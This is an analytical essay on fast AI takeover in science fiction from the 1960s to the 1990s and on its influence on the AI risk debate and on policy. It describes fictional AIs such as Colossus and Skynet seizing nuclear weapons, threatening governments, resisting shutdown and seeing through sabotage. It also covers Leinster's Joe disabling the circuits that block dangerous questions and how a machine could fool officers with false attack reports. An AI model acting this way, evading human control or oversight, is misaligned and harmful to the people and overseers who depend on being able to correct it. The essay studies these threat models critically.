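# Fast AI takeover in science fiction, 1960s to 1990s, and its influence on the debate about runaway AI

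## What a fast takeover is, and the stories that came before 1960

In many science fiction stories, an artificial mind gains control of the world, or a decisive part of it, before people can respond. Such a fast takeover usually takes minutes, hours or days. The best-known examples appeared between the 1960s and the 1990s. They have also come up in the debate about real AI, where researchers and forecasters argue over how quickly machines might pass human ability and whether anyone could stop them.

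A slightly older example, Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), is one of the shortest, at about a page. An engineer called Dwar Ev throws a switch that joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine. His colleague Dwar Reyn asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, reprints the story and reads it as an early treatment of the Singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's later name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes old models of the future useless. Hipple focuses mostly on how readily people would worship such a machine. The timing deserves as much attention, because Dwar Ev is too slow to stop the machine even though he is standing beside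 the switch and sees the danger at once.

### Control and ability

A takeover, in which AI gains control, is different from a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. A fast or "hard" takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and a slow or "soft" one takes years or decades, although some writers draw the line elsewhere. One possible cause of a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's term for the runaway improvement that follows when machines design better machines.

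In "Answer", takeoff and takeover happen at the same throw of a switch, but either could happen without the other. A machine could become far more intelligent than any human overnight and still hold only the powers its owners had given it. A much less intelligent machine that already ran the missiles or the telephone exchanges could take over without becoming any more intelligent. The two could also happen at different speeds, with a takeoff that lasted thirty years ending in a takeover that took an afternoon.

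Whether a fast takeoff is plausible and whether a fast takeover is plausible depend on different facts. How fast a takeoff could go depends on how hard it is to improve a mind, and on the hardware, experiments and time the improvement needs. How fast a takeover could go depends on what the mind is connected to, who depends on it, and who can switch it off. A good argument for a fast takeoff therefore doesn't show whether anyone could switch the mind off.

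Fast-takeover stories mostly use the same five parts. First, a machine crosses a threshold, perhaps because of a last connection or a faulty component. It then becomes more capable, spreads to other machines, and gains control of something that people need or fear. Finally, people resist, but too late.

Brown's one-page story includes all five parts, though in a different order, because his engineers spread the machinery from planet to planet before any mind exists. He leaves the fourth part unexplained, never saying how a calculating machine comes to control lightning. Writers who wanted the plot to be convincing had to supply an explanation, and it took a while before a good one was available.

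### Butler, Turing and the test of influence

The idea that machines might supplant people is much older than the idea that they might do it quickly. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines", an article by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler recalled in a preface to his novel *Erewhon* that the article was the first part of the book he wrote. *Erewhon* (Butler, 1872) is a satire set in an imaginary country that has outlawed most machinery. A professor there had written a treatise, "The Book of the Machines", arguing that machines would eventually replace the human race. The inhabitants took it so seriously that they destroyed all machines except those in use for more than 271 years and banned further invention.

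Butler's professor bases his argument on how fast machines are changing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and compares that with how far machines have advanced in the last thousand. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are turning into something else, rather than any existing machine, and he thinks it will never be safe to put much trust in their moral sense. This change is fast only by the standard of evolution, since the professor pictures where it leads after a hundred thousand years of accumulated progress.

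*Erewhon* has no sudden takeover and no single mind that could carry one out. But it does explain why resistance might come too late, and more convincingly than a lightning strike does. The professor warns that people rely so heavily on steam power that withdrawing it suddenly would bring a general breakdown and a time of anarchy. If switching the machines off is ruinous, they do not have to defend themselves. The Erewhonians escape because they act early and accept the disruption.

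Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded much of computer science, took up the idea in a BBC radio talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and so people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", in the way that Butler mentions in *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, classes the passage as describing a potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover. That seems a bit generous, because Turing applies "not long" only to the growth of the machines' ability, without giving a number, and "at some stage" could mean any time. In his other broadcast of 1951, he said the danger would arrive within the next millennium, if it came at all, and allowed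 that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

Whatever Turing meant about speed, his debt to Butler is unusually well documented, and *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) collects the evidence. Turing named Butler's novel *Erewhon* on the radio and listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. His mother, Sara Turing, remembered that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and thought it had "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". Her recollection is second-hand and hedged, so it is weaker evidence than his own references. Gonçalves also finds Butler's idea in a report Turing wrote in 1948, which does not cite Butler. The other evidence makes this influence probable, but the report alone would show only that the two men had similar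 ideas.

The same standard applies to every later claim that a story shaped the debate about AI. Evidence can be a citation, an author's testimony, or a term that someone has visibly borrowed. Even close similarity is not enough on its own, because people often arrive at an idea separately. lukeprog said one reason for compiling the timeline was that it might help readers judge how often people reach such conclusions about AI independently. In an essay on a story from 1946, the Computer History Museum concedes that direct influences of science fiction on technology are difficult to find, and says it is much easier to find people who first fell in love with science through fiction. But a novel that made someone want to be a computer scientist may not have supplied any of that person's later arguments.

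### From two days to ten trillion years

John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) is an early magazine story about a fast takeoff. It describes a future in which two million people live at leisure among thinking machines, until invaders arrive from another star with a beam that kills everything living but leaves machinery unharmed. More ships are several days away, so the machines spend a day building F-1, a new kind of brain that holds all the science of the past six centuries. F-1 wrecks its own generators while building F-2. F-2 says F-1 is not worth repairing, since "my type is better", and dissolves it. F-2 then makes a ruling machine, designs a fleet and builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high, which it uses to create a being of pure force.

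The first of these beings calls F-2 inefficient and fires on it. F-2, which still controls the power plant, destroys the being. The second, finished at sunrise, is friendly and sends the invaders home. The whole development takes about two days.

Yet the machines never take over. They fight for their makers throughout. The invaders kill everyone on Earth except two men, whom F-2 shields, and the machines inherit a solar system with almost no humans left. Campbell's story has the runaway improvement that later writers would put at the centre of the takeover plot, but his machines use it to try to save humanity, and they fail.

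He also provides a good case for the test of influence. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann said that automata building other automata could become "explosive" above a critical level of complexity, with each machine producing a more capable successor. lukeprog quotes the passage as coming close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It also closely resembles F-1 building F-2, which came seventeen years earlier. But the resemblance doesn't show influence, because von Neumann's work on a theory of self-reproducing machines is enough to explain how he reached the idea.

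Fourteen years after Campbell's story, Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) described the opposite case, in which a machine gains control suddenly with hardly any takeoff. A "logic" is a household screen with a keyboard. It connects to a "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts, which connects to all the other tanks in the country. Joe is a logic with a manufacturing flaw too small for the factory's gauges to detect. A family goes out at noon on a Sunday and leaves him on. By two o'clock he has rearranged the relays in the tank and disabled the circuits that block dangerous questions, and logics everywhere are inviting their users to ask how to do anything they want.

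A repairman jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife and receives a recipe for an undetectable poisoning. A fourteen-year-old boy gets a superb method of counterfeiting. Over the next twenty-four hours there are fifty-four more robberies than usual, all beautifully planned. Joe means no harm and only wants to work properly. The damage comes from what people do with a service that answers any question from anyone. Leinster's narrator, another repairman, distinguishes Joe from "these ambitious robots you read about" that decide to wipe out the human race, so that plot was evidently stale by 1946. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers kill all of humanity but one man, was by then a quarter of a century old.

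At seven in the evening the family comes home and the tired father turns Joe off. The trouble stops at once across the network, without his knowing he has done anything. It resumes on Monday when the children switch Joe on again. The narrator finally gets Joe unplugged and into a cellar, and he sometimes thinks about taking an axe to it.

Resistance works here because one of the five parts is missing. Joe's control reaches everywhere, but Joe himself exists only in a box in somebody's flat. If he had copied himself into the tank, he would have survived the loss of that box. The hardware is also a weak point. The Computer History Museum observes that Leinster built his machines out of relays, the switches used in telephone exchanges and early computers, which were too slow for work at this speed without great expense.

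Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) appeared two years after "Answer" and reaches a rather similar ending much more slowly. In 2061 two tipsy technicians, on a five-dollar bet, ask a giant computer called Multivac whether anyone can reverse the running-down of the universe, and it replies that it has insufficient data. People put the same question to its successors over the next ten trillion years, while humanity gradually merges with the machine. The last successor works out the answer after the stars have gone out, and then says "Let there be light". Asimov's computer needs the lifetime of the universe to become the god that Brown's becomes at the throw of a switch. Nobody in Asimov's story tries to switch the computer off, because nobody ever feels that something has been lost. A machine can become godlike at any speed, and without a takeover.

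### What changed around 1960

Until about 1960, a writer depicting a sudden takeover had to invent the equipment for it, as Brown did with his switch and Leinster with his tank. Around then, much of that equipment was coming into ordinary use.

Telephone callers in Englewood, New Jersey, began dialling distant American cities without an operator in 1951, and British callers could dial long distance from Bristol in 1958. Automatic switches now connected these calls, so there was no longer an operator who might notice something odd and refuse to connect a call. Computers were beginning to exchange data over the same lines. The largest such system was the US Air Force's SAGE, whose first centre began work in 1958. It fed radar reports into a chain of very big computers, which passed information to one another and could send steering instructions to fighter aircraft in flight. In July 1962 the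 satellite Telstar began relaying telephone calls and television across the Atlantic.

Each of these supplied something the earlier stories had lacked or had to make up. Automatic exchanges and linked computers gave a mind somewhere to spread. A satellite put part of the network out of physical reach. Air defence gave a computer a working connection to weapons, where Brown had resorted to lightning. It also gave people a reason to leave the computer running, much as steam had for Butler's professor, because no government would casually switch off its own warning system.

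The dates alone can't show how much this hardware prompted the stories of the next decade, so the evidence has to come from the writers' own accounts. The real systems were also much less independent than the fictional ones. In SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, officers at consoles still decided which aircraft to intercept.

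## Telephone and computer networks that wake up

Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" begins just after a new satellite service has linked the world's telephone exchanges. According to a 1960s essay in American Heritage, three such satellites, spaced evenly around the equator, could connect any two points on the globe, and the wavelengths they used had room for billions of telephone channels.

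The satellites go into service at midnight. At 0150 Greenwich Mean Time on 1 December 1975, every telephone in the world rings. A quarter of a billion people pick up and hear a sound like the roar of the sea. After about twenty seconds the dialling tone returns, and most of them assume it was a wrong number.

By lunchtime a group of engineers from the Post Office Research Station are arguing about it in a café. John Williams, a mathematician who writes science fiction on the side, thinks the telephone system has become conscious. He argues that a brain is a system of switches, the neurons, joined by nerves, just as an automatic exchange is a system of switches joined by wires. A colleague objects that the brain has about fifteen billion neurons, far more than any exchange has switches. Williams replies that the world's exchanges together passed that total in the 1960s and now have about five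 times as many switches, but until yesterday they worked more or less separately. He compares them to two lumps of uranium, which do nothing apart and explode when someone brings them together. Another engineer explains the delay by saying that the mind was conceived at midnight and born at 0150, and that the ringing was its "birth cry".

As the engineers talk, things go wrong around them, and they are slow to connect the events. The café lights flicker, an airliner passes overhead much too low, and a friend shows them a bank statement that puts him almost a billion pounds in credit. Fire engines go by, the traffic stops, and the inside pages of the newspaper are gibberish. Williams supposes that a newborn mind would look for food, which here means electricity, and then start to play, and somebody remarks that babies break things.

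One engineer points out that they only have to switch off the satellites to put things back as they were yesterday. Then they turn on the one o'clock news and hear that American bases have launched missiles and nobody knows why, that the banks and stock exchanges have closed, and that the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground. The broadcast then cuts out mid-sentence.

The takeover lasts about thirteen hours, and for most of that time people don't know there is anything to resist. In Leinster's story, a father could stop Joe by turning off one household machine. Clarke's engineers also have an off switch, but it is a radio command to equipment in orbit, and the mind takes control of that equipment first.

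Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" came out in *Playboy* in January 1965, although History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* gives 1961 and SF Encyclopedia's *Playboy* gives January 1964. The bibliography for Gary Westfahl's *Arthur C. Clarke* (2018) places the story in volume 12, number 1, and lists two other Clarke stories from May and August 1964 in volume 11, which puts volume 12 in 1965. The title plays on an old worry. Hipple quotes Hugo Gernsback, who founded the first science fiction magazine, complaining in 1931 about writers who made machines into "a Frankenstein monster".

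### Mike and *The Lawnmower Man*

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike runs the machinery of a penal colony on the Moon. The authorities installed him to calculate the paths of cargo, then kept adding memory, control over other computers, circuits for making associations, and a supply of random numbers. Manny, the technician who narrates the book, says the human brain has about ten billion neurons. By his third year, Mike had more than one and a half times as many of the electronic equivalent, and then he woke up. Manny has heard from psychologists that a brain automatically becomes self-aware once it has enough associational paths, and he doesn't think it matters whether the paths are protein or platinum.

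Mike also issues a janitor a pay cheque for ten quadrillion dollars too much, which looks much like the bank statement in Clarke's story of the year before. But absurd sums from computers were an easy joke in the 1960s, and the likeness alone can't show that Heinlein had read Clarke. Clarke's network has only just woken and makes its error by accident, whereas Mike is trying to be funny, and Manny spends much of the early chapters teaching him which jokes work. Mike never tries to rule anybody, and he helps the colonists win a revolution largely because he wants company.

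The film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) is much more likely to have borrowed from Clarke. A scientist uses drugs and virtual reality to raise the intelligence of a gardener called Jobe, who decides to leave his body and move into a company's main computer. Jobe announces that his "birth cry" will be every telephone on the planet ringing at once. The scientist locks the computer's outside lines, but Jobe finds one that is still open, and the film ends with telephones ringing all over the world. The image and the phrase both match Clarke's, and two writers are unlikely to have come up with both independently. The film's official source, a Stephen King story with the same title, has no computers in it. Jobe's mind comes from a person, however, so the network is only a place for it to move to.

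### Do enough switches make a mind?

Clarke's story depends on the idea, more or less shared by Heinlein's psychologists, that connecting enough switches produces a mind, whatever the switches were built to do. Because this claim is about quantity, it can be tested with numbers. In a speech for the telephone's centenary, *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone* (Clarke, 1977), Clarke put the number of telephones in the world at about one for every ten people, or roughly 400 million.

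| What is counted | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Neurons in a brain, according to Clarke's engineers | 15 billion |
| Switches in the world's exchanges, according to Williams | 75 billion |
| Neurons in a brain, modern estimate | 86 billion |
| Synapses, the junctions between neurons | 100 trillion or more |
| Telephones in the mid-1970s | 400 million |
| Devices connected to the internet in 2025 | 20 billion |
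| Transistors in one Nvidia H100, a chip of 2022 | 80 billion |

Clarke's engineers underestimated the size of the brain, and by the modern estimate their 75 billion switches are slightly fewer than its neurons. The corrected figure hardly makes it more plausible that enough connected switches will wake up, because a single computer chip now holds about as many switches as Williams's entire telephone system, all permanently wired together, and it does not wake up when plugged in. Chips like this run today's AI, but only when somebody loads a program that took a great deal of separate work to make.

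People still compare computer networks to brains. In an interview with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, Farndale (2008) remarked that the Web had more pages than the brain has neurons. But a web page, unlike a neuron, is a stored document that does nothing until someone requests it.

Counting neurons also leaves out how densely they are connected. With 400 million telephones, there are about 80 quadrillion possible pairs, far more than the brain's synapses. Williams counts these possible connections, but a brain's synapses are all in place at once. If each telephone makes one call at a time, only 200 million pairs can be connected at any moment, half a million times fewer than the brain's synapses. Today's internet comes closer. If each of its twenty billion devices kept fifty connections open, which is probably generous, it would have about half a trillion connections,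 still two hundred times fewer than the brain's synapses.

Distance would be a handicap too, because a mind that relied on satellite links to connect its parts would think rather slowly. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, while signals cross a brain in a few hundredths of a second.

A bigger problem is that connecting things doesn't make them learn. *A Web Around the World, Part 6* (2022) describes the first telephone exchanges, where a caller told the operator whom he wanted and the operator joined the two lines with a cable. Automatic exchanges do the same job with switches. When a call ends the switches reset, and the next call goes through much as it would have anyway, so an old-fashioned exchange could handle a billion calls without learning from any of them. In a brain, activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others,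 and neuroscientists think this is a large part of how brains learn. Newer networks do adjust their routes to the traffic, but to meet targets that engineers chose, such as avoiding congestion.

Being connected doesn't give a network goals either. Williams infers its goals by comparing it to a baby. Babies look for food because they inherited a drive that helped their ancestors survive. A telephone exchange has no such ancestors, and it already gets all the electricity it needs. Apart from the comparison, Clarke gives the network no reason to play with airliners, let alone to defend its satellites.

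The breakdowns Clarke describes are more believable than a network that develops a mind. On 15 January 1990, an AT&T switching centre in New York reset itself. The messages it sent on recovering triggered a software fault in neighbouring centres, which then reset and passed the problem on. About half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed for nine hours. Clarke was right that connecting the exchanges would let trouble in one place spread everywhere, but an ordinary bug is enough to cause it.

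### The case for emergence

There are better arguments for Williams's view than the one he makes about lumps of uranium. They rest on emergence, in which a whole has abilities that none of its parts has. No single neuron in a brain understands a sentence, so the fact that no single switch in a network understands one is not evidence that the network can't.

Sudden thresholds are also real. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied networks formed by adding links at random between a very large number of points. While the points have fewer than one link each on average, they form small, separate clusters. Once the average passes one, a single giant cluster appears. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a network of simple on-off units could store memories that no single unit held, and could recover a whole memory from a fragment. Large language models are probably the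 best evidence, since they consist of very simple operations repeated on an enormous scale and can do many things that nobody programmed into them.

However, passing Erdős and Rényi's threshold gives a network only routes between its points, which a telephone network is already built to provide. Hopfield's network can remember because he set the strength of each connection with a learning rule that strengthens the links between units that are active together. Language models start with random settings and produce nonsense until their developers train them on huge amounts of text with a definite measure of success. In the last two cases the ability does emerge from the network, but only after somebody supplies the learning that Clarke's engineers leave out.

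The neuroscientist Christof Koch has come closer than most to defending the idea that a network could wake up. In a 2013 interview with *Wired*, he estimated that the internet had ten thousand times as many transistors as a brain has synapses, and said that on his view of consciousness it feels like something to be the internet. He added that the comparison with a brain depends on how well integrated the internet is, and that its computers keep switching from one connection to another, whereas a brain stays connected all the time. His view is controversial, but even if he is right, a takeover would require the internet to want something and know how to get it, and feeling something doesn't guarantee either.

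In his centenary speech, Clarke forecast a pocket device that would work like a human secretary. It would provide more and more services as electronic intelligence developed, and would eventually have a personality of its own. This forecast is much closer to Mike, who wakes after years of being given more to do, than to the telephone exchanges in Clarke's own story.

### Berners-Lee, Markoff and the test of influence

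The best-known claim about the story's influence concerns the Web. According to the SF Encyclopedia, reading it sowed one of the seeds of the internet in Berners-Lee's mind. FactorDaily's *Reading Playboy for the stories* calls it a seed of the Web instead, and adds that Berners-Lee himself credits the story. History of Information quotes a line similar to the SF Encyclopedia's from the *Independent*, which calls him the father of the internet. But Berners-Lee invented the Web, in 1989, as W3C's *Tim Berners-Lee* correctly states, and the internet already existed by then.

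All of these reports are second-hand. In *Weaving the Web* (1999), Berners-Lee complains that many accounts of the Web's origin are distorted or "just plain wrong". He attributes the Web to "many influences on my mind" and half-formed thoughts, and mentions no story in that passage. Clarke may well have been one influence among many, but the evidence for this is what journalists said Berners-Lee told them. Berners-Lee was nine when the story appeared in *Playboy*, so he is more likely to have read it later, perhaps in Clarke's 1972 collection *The Wind from the Sun*.

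If the influence is real, it's strange, because a story about the danger of connecting everything would have encouraged someone to connect a great deal more. It also wouldn't show that Clarke had changed anyone's mind about AI.

Author Wars' *Dial F for Frankenstein* lists reprints of Clarke's story as late as 2019, so plenty of people have had the chance to read it, but someone who remembers a network waking up may easily be thinking of another story. In *Help me find an old sci-fi short story*, the forum user merocet (2006) asked about a story in which the world's telephones become sentient and start matching up people who might like each other. The first replies suggested Clarke's story, David Brin's *Earth* and William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. merocet had read all three and wondered whether the remembered story was a mixture of them. Later replies added Jane, the network mind in Orson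 Scott Card's novels. One reply quoted Clarke's opening line with the year as 2005 instead of 1975.

Firmer evidence comes from "The Coming Superbrain", an article by the technology reporter John Markoff, which cites Clarke's story and so shows that it reached the public debate about AI. The article appeared in the *New York Times* on 24 May 2009, after Vinge had suggested that large computer networks might "wake up", and it discussed whether machines would soon surpass people. History of Information quotes Markoff's summary of the story, in which the telephone network behaves like a newborn baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Markoff used the story to show how old the idea was, and gave no argument that connection alone could produce a mind. He also wrote that the story "foretold" such a network, which gives it too much credit, since by 2009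 the worldwide telephone network had operated for decades with no sign of waking up.

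## Defence computers that seize the weapons

Clarke never explains how a telephone network could launch American missiles, but in stories about defence computers, people put the machine in charge of the missiles before anything goes wrong, usually to save time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so a government that wants to respond before it lands has even less time to detect the launch, check that it is real and decide what to do. A computer can do all of this faster, and it won't panic or fall asleep. Once it has the authority to fire, it only has to start using the weapons for a purpose its owners didn't intend, and doesn't need to spread, build anything or win anyone over first.

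### Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the scientist Charles Forbin builds a computer to run the American nuclear arsenal. The computer sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains, and in the film it has its own reactor and a radioactive moat. Forbin's team designed these defences to keep enemies out, but they keep the team out too. The president tells the world that control has passed to Colossus permanently, and presents this as a safety feature.

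In the film, the guests are still celebrating when Colossus reports another system like it and gives the coordinates. The Soviet Union then announces Guardian, its own defence computer. The two machines ask to be linked, and both governments agree. Their exchange begins with "2 × 1 = 2", which amuses the people watching. Within hours the machines have worked through known mathematics and moved on to mathematics that nobody recognises, in a language only the two machines can read.

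The leaders become alarmed and cut the link. The machines demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at a Siberian oil field and Guardian fires one at an air base in Texas. The leaders give in while the missiles are in the air. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the other destroys the oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers stop both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands.

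The decisive part of the takeover therefore takes less time than a missile needs to cross the Arctic. The film doesn't date its events, but no more than a few days seem to have passed since the president switched Colossus on. The rest apparently takes weeks. The machines merge, put Forbin under constant surveillance, have Guardian's designer killed and aim the missiles at countries that don't yet obey them. Forbin's side plans to replace the warheads' triggers with fakes during routine servicing, a plan that would take three years. Colossus notices, lets them carry on for a while, and then detonates two of the missiles as a lesson.

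Colossus hardly changes its aim. Forbin built it to prevent war, and it does so by ruling everyone, because it has concluded that this is the reliable way.

### Skynet and AM

James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) covers the whole takeover in a few lines of dialogue. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains that the military trusted a new network of defence computers, called Skynet, to run everything. The network became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". That speed is hard to believe. A Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers of 1984, could do at most several hundred calculations in a microsecond, and light travels only 300 metres in that time, so computers at different bases could not have exchanged signals before the decision was made. The speed also makes no difference to the takeover, because Skynet's missiles would still have taken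 half an hour to arrive.

*Terminator 2* (1991) gives a timetable for the takeover. Congress funds Skynet because stealth bombers fitted with a new kind of computer have flown without crews and built up a perfect record. The system goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from human decision-makers. It learns at a "geometric" rate, which suggests compounding growth, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires at Russia because it knows that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

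Skynet learns for 25 days, and its attack probably takes about an hour. People often merge the two when they remember the film, but the difference matters because the operators could have switched Skynet off on any of those days. They try only once it can resist. It is also unclear why Skynet needed 25 days, since its one clever move, attacking Russia, depends on knowing that Russia would retaliate, and every Cold War strategist knew that.

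Skynet doesn't really succeed in taking over, either. It wrecks civilisation in a morning, but according to Reese, the human resistance has smashed its defences by 2029, 32 years later, and Skynet sends a killer back in time because it has lost the war. Colossus gets control of the world while killing a tiny fraction as many people.

Even so, Skynet became the famous one. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), a review in the magazine's issue on AI, describes it as long synonymous with AI for people who know their pop culture, and as the embodiment of the Singularity, which the review explains as the point where technology moves beyond our control. That explanation confuses an AI's ability with human control over it. *Terminator 2* shows why the two need separating, because in the film people give up control on 4 August, before Skynet has learned anything.

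Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has a similar background. China, Russia and America each build a computer to run a world war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers becomes conscious, absorbs the others and calls itself AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it has been torturing for 109 years when the story begins. *The Terminator* carries a credit to Ellison's works, but the credit doesn't show that AM inspired Skynet. It came from a legal settlement that Cameron resented, and Ellison's complaint was about "Soldier", a television script in which fighters from the future arrive in the present.

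### What the machine needs intelligence for

Very little of this requires a superintelligence. Colossus threatens to let a missile land unless somebody restores the link by a certain time, and a simple program could carry out that threat if it controlled the missiles and nobody could reach it. The new mathematics impresses the scientists but has nothing to do with the threat. Colossus needs its intelligence more to think of making a threat, to cooperate with Guardian, and later to see through the sabotage.

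Real warning systems have come close to causing disasters without any artificial intelligence. In November 1979 a training exercise got into the live computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a huge Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced another false warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the report was false. If any of these systems had been able to fire by itself, it might have started a nuclear war much like the one in *Terminator 2* without being self-aware.

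There was real pressure to give computers more control over weapons. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls meeting General James Hartinger, the commander of NORAD, who said the Department of Defense was always trying to make him speed things up by taking people "out of the loop". Hartinger mentioned the false alarms and said he slept well because he was in charge. Lasker was recalling a conversation from some forty years earlier, so the exact words may not be reliable, but the worry about speed was common. The Soviet Union went further than most people realised at the time. Its Perimeter system, in service from about 1985, could pass on the order to fire if an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

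The least realistic part of these stories is how completely people hand over control. In the 1980s an American missile launch needed officers in separate places to check codes and turn keys, so a rogue computer at headquarters could not have launched the missiles without them. *Terminator 2* covers the removal of all those people in one line of dialogue. In practice governments would have to remove them stage by stage, and so far they have chosen not to. In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was only a statement, with no means of checking compliance.

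Keeping a person in the sequence may also help less than it seems to. An officer with six minutes to decide and only the computer's display to go on is likely to do what the display suggests. A machine trying to start a war could then do so without authority to fire, by reporting a false attack. It would have to fool several sources at once, because officers found the mistakes in 1979 and 1980 by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations. That would take considerable ability, so superintelligence matters more when the handover is incomplete. *Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026) compares fictional weapons with existing autonomous and partly autonomous ones, and treats science fiction as a kind of speculative model of how military automation erodes human control. Colossus is a fairly good model of complete erosion, but a less useful model of partial erosion.

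An arsenal also doesn't explain how a machine stays in power. Missiles can threaten and kill people, but they are useful for almost nothing else. Colossus needs technicians to service its warheads, which gives Forbin's side a chance to act against it. Skynet has a worse problem, since it kills many of the people who run the power stations and make the spare parts. The films solve this with automated factories, which must have survived a nuclear war and already been able to run without people. So control of the weapons might be enough for a fast takeover of governments that want to survive, but to do without people, a machine would first need a whole industrial economy.

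### Reagan and *WarGames*

The film *WarGames* (1983), which Lasker wrote with Walter Parkes, begins with a drill in which 22 per cent of American missile crews fail to launch when ordered. The Air Force replaces them with a computer. A teenager looking for video games dials into it by accident and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to launch the real missiles. It gives up after playing noughts and crosses against itself and working out that some games have no winner. The film depicts two separate dangers, an outsider who can break into a military computer and a computer that controls the weapons.

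Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he had arranged the screening with Nancy Reagan's office. On 8 June the president interrupted a White House meeting to describe the plot, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) quotes a newspaper account of Vessey's answer a week later: "the problem is much worse than you think." On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

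The journalist Fred Kaplan, who tells this story in *Dark Territory*, says Reagan's question set off a chain of memos, studies and meetings that ended in the directive. A CIA routing sheet attached to an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), gives some support for this. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had set up a working group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, supplied a draft that also covered computers, and the CIA official who filled in the sheet thought this changed the scope significantly.

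The timing fits Kaplan's account well, but it would also fit a routine update of a six-year-old policy. The sheet doesn't mention the film or the president's question. Others were also pressing for action. A House subcommittee reported on computer security in April 1984, five months before the directive, according to 1985 testimony from GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. But the film had some influence on Congress too. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering laws against hacking watched clips from it.

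For years before the film was made, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Defense Department that outsiders could get into its computers. He also advised Lasker and Parkes, and assured them that their plot was possible because officers left connections open so that they could work from home. Through the film, Ware's warning reached a president who might never have read his work. The film seems to have made the government pay attention sooner, even though the substance of the warning was already available inside the government.

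*WarGames* was also a warning about hackers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the published text of NSDD-145, identifies the threats as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals who might intercept messages or get into computers without permission. It does not mention machines that make decisions for themselves. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the film-makers, has said that the film's true legacy was to put more people back in control of the weapons. Nothing in the published directive supports this, though officials removed at least one paragraph before releasing it. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, rejects the idea that films shaped the president's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says Reagan had formed those views long before.

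Congress objected to how much power the directive gave the NSA over civilian computers and passed a law to limit the agency's role. MEL Magazine reports that the main committee set out in the directive never formed, but the Systems Security Steering Group did issue its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) under the directive's authority.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

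Forty years later another president, Joe Biden, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David. Its villain, a sentient AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required leading developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Fortune (2023) reported two days later that the film had "helped inspire" the order.

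The claim comes from an Associated Press report, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*. Boak and O'Brien (2023) interviewed Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had seen the film with the president. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI before the film, he would have seen plenty to worry about. This suggests that Biden was already concerned. The report also describes months of preparation, including two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of the president's science advisers. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard software that could copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

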